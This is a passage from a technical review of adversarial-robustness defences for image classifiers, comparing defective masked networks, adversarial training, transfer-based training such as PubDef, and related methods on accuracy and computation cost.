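Thermometer encoding scores 87% to 88% against perturbations from an ordinary network, and adversarial training scores 86%. Both fall to between 64% and 67% when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. Luo and colleagues never tested a defective network against perturbations of this second kind, so their ranking holds only for attackers who use ordinary networks.

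### Adversarially trained defective networks

Adversarial training protects far better against white-box attacks than these defences do. The network of Madry and colleagues keeps 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8, while the defective ResNet-18 at $p = 0.3$ withstands only 2.86% of attacks on images it classifies correctly.

The two defences can be combined, because a fixed mask does not affect how the network learns from perturbed images. Luo and colleagues adversarially trained a defective network and report that it withstands 51.6% of 7-step PGD attacks, compared with 50.0% for a standard network. They conclude that the combination does better.

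This may be wrong, because the two figures may cover different images. The 50.0% matches the figure from Madry and colleagues, which counts all test images. The 51.6% may leave out images that the target misclassifies even without an attack, as most of Luo and colleagues' defence rates do. If so, the standard network's comparable rate is 50.0 / 87.3, or 57.3%, and the masks reduced robustness by nearly six percentage points.

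Even if both figures cover all pictures, the attack is too weak for a 1.6-point difference to show which network is more robust. Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowers the standard network's accuracy by 4.2 points, and the paper does not report the defective network's 20-step accuracy, keep probability or clean accuracy. The experiment therefore does not show whether masks help an adversarially trained network.

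### Computation and clean accuracy

Adversarial training needs much more computation than training a defective network. With seven PGD steps per image, each training step takes about eight forward and backward passes, seven to find the perturbation and one to update the weights. A defective network needs only one forward and backward pass per step, like an ordinary network. In principle the masks also save a little computation, because the units fixed at zero can be skipped.

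The adversarially trained network in the comparison is also larger. Computation in a convolutional layer grows with the product of its input and output channels, so a network 2.5 times as wide needs about six times as much. Together, the two factors mean that the adversarially trained network needs about 50 times as much computation per training image, if the networks are equally deep. Part of this difference is a design choice, but Madry and colleagues found that adversarial training works better in wide networks.

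Adversarial training and the masks both reduce clean accuracy. It falls from 95.2% to 87.3% for Madry and colleagues' network, a loss of 7.9 points, and from 95.39% to 91.12% with the masks, a loss of 4.3 points.

Whether the higher clean accuracy is worth the weaker white-box defence depends on how often such attacks occur. Suppose that a share $a$ of all pictures carries a white-box perturbation and that the defective network misclassifies all of these. The two networks are then equally accurate overall when

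$$91.12(1 - a) = 87.3(1 - a) + 45.8a,$$

which gives $a \approx 7.7\%$. Below that share the defective network makes fewer mistakes overall. But an attacker chooses which pictures to alter, and a few errors on important pictures may matter more than many errors on others.

### Dependence on the attack used in training

Luo and colleagues also object that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack used during training. This is clearly true of training on FGSM examples. When Madry and colleagues trained networks this way with a large perturbation limit, the networks had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on clean pictures.

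For example, suppose only one pixel can change, by at most 8. The loss is 0.2 at the original value, rises to 4.0 at +3 and falls back to 0.3 at +8. FGSM jumps to +8, so the network trains on a harmless example. PGD with steps of 2 moves to +2, then +4, and stays near the peak. A network trained on FGSM examples can therefore lower its training loss by making the loss surface more curved, without becoming harder to fool.

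The objection applies much less to training on PGD examples. The network of Madry and colleagues keeps 46.8% accuracy against CW, slightly more than against 20-step PGD, although it was never trained on CW examples. However, Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection when the attacker measures perturbation size in another way. Perturbations larger than those used in training can also defeat the defence. On MNIST, accuracy drops sharply soon after the limit exceeds the trained value of 0.3.

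Defective networks train on clean pictures, so their weights cannot overfit to an attack, but their keep probability $p$ can. In the Random Mask comparison, Luo and colleagues chose $p = 0.15$ after plotting clean accuracy against the defence rate under the same kind of PGD attack. Choosing among a few values allows much less overfitting than training millions of weights, but it still favours the attack used in the plot.

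### Training on transferred examples

If transfer attacks are the main threat, a network can train on transferred perturbations directly. The experimenter computes each perturbation $\delta_S(x)$ on a fixed source network $S$ and minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[J_\theta(x + \delta_S(x),\, y)\right].$$

In ordinary adversarial training, the perturbation changes with the parameters $\theta$. In a transfer-based attack, it does not depend on $\theta$, so the experimenter can compute it once and reuse it. The network also cannot weaken the attack by changing its gradient, as it can when trained on FGSM examples.

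*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends this idea by training on perturbations from several source networks, as well as single-step perturbations from the network being trained. Using several sources makes it harder for the network to learn the peculiarities of any single source.

The method claims only black-box security, so Athalye and colleagues left it out of their re-tests. Madry and colleagues object that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way. Athalye and colleagues tested a related method, cascade adversarial training, which trains a new network on single-step attacks against it and on PGD-type examples from an earlier network. With perturbations limited to 0.015, about half the usual limit, it kept roughly 15% accuracy, compared with over 70% for standard adversarial training.

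Protection against transfer can also fail when the attack changes. Dong and colleagues attacked eight ImageNet defences using perturbations computed over shifted copies of each image, and three of those defences were networks from ensemble adversarial training. These networks had been trained to resist ordinary transferred perturbations, but the new perturbations were designed to depend less on the source network.

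A more recent method, PubDef, has the same aim as defective networks. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2024) present it in *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*. They assume an attacker who cannot access the target's parameters and uses publicly available networks as sources. They argue that most attackers lack the expertise and access needed for strong white-box attacks, while anyone can obtain public networks.

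PubDef trains the target on perturbations from a small set of public networks. Attacks tend to transfer best between networks with similar training, so the set includes one network from each of four groups: ordinary networks, networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and networks trained to tolerate corrupted images. If each network represents its group well, the defence should also work against attacks from public networks outside the set.

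Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with 24 public networks and 11 attack methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Under the strongest of these attacks on ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was 78%, two points below that of an undefended network.

The PubDef evaluation is a much harder test than any used on defective networks, because it includes adversarially trained sources and reports the worst result over many combinations of source and attack. Luo and colleagues used only ordinary public designs as outside sources and published no transfer results for ImageNet. A direct comparison would require running the PubDef attacks on a defective network.

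PubDef's main limit is its assumption that attackers use public source models. Its threat model excludes an attacker who trains a private source with the PubDef method. Similarly, the main tests of defective networks don't cover an attacker who trains a defective source. The two defences could be combined, since PubDef changes the training images and defective networks use masks to change the layers.

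### Architecture within adversarial training

An adversarially trained network still needs a suitable architecture. To study this, Madry and colleagues changed only a network's width and compared ordinary, FGSM and PGD training. On MNIST, they started with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and repeatedly doubled the size. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide.

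The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every picture. As width increased, the loss on adversarial examples fell. Madry and colleagues argue that a simple boundary between classes can separate the original pictures, but keeping the whole box of perturbed pictures around each one on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary, and therefore a larger network.

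This is a reason to expect masks and adversarial training to conflict. At $p = 0.1$ the masks remove 90% of the outputs in the layers they cover, and the loss of clean accuracy suggests that they limit what the network can learn. Adding channels might restore some of that capacity, but Luo and colleagues tried wider defective networks only with ordinary training.

The two papers also differ on how width affects transfer. Madry and colleagues found that larger networks resist transferred perturbations better, and that the gradients of source and target become less correlated as width increases. In the experiments on defective networks, switching off whole channels made a network narrower and more resistant to PGD examples from a DenseNet-121. The two findings are compatible if resistance depends on how much the target differs from the source, because widening or narrowing the target can increase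 that difference.

Other changes to the layers have often failed to improve adversarial training. Models that combined it with thermometer encoding, ME-Net or k-WTA turned out to be less robust than models that used adversarial training alone. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make each picture more probable, did not increase robustness when Athalye and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Defective layers leave the gradient usable, so they should at least avoid the weak training attacks that limited several of these designs.

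A useful test would be to adversarially train the same network with and without masks, at several keep probabilities and widths, and attack every version with AutoAttack on the full test set. If its results hold up against attacks adapted to it, MeanSparse shows that changing the layers can help even networks that are already much more robust. It reports robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8 and 62.12% on ImageNet at a limit of 4, up from earlier records of 73.71% and 59.56%.

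These 2024 results show that the baseline in the comparison with defective networks is dated. White-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 46% in 2017. The two networks above 73% also have clean accuracies of more than 93%, so they no longer fall below the defective network's 91.12%. However, they are far larger and train on many additional generated images, so they need much more computation.
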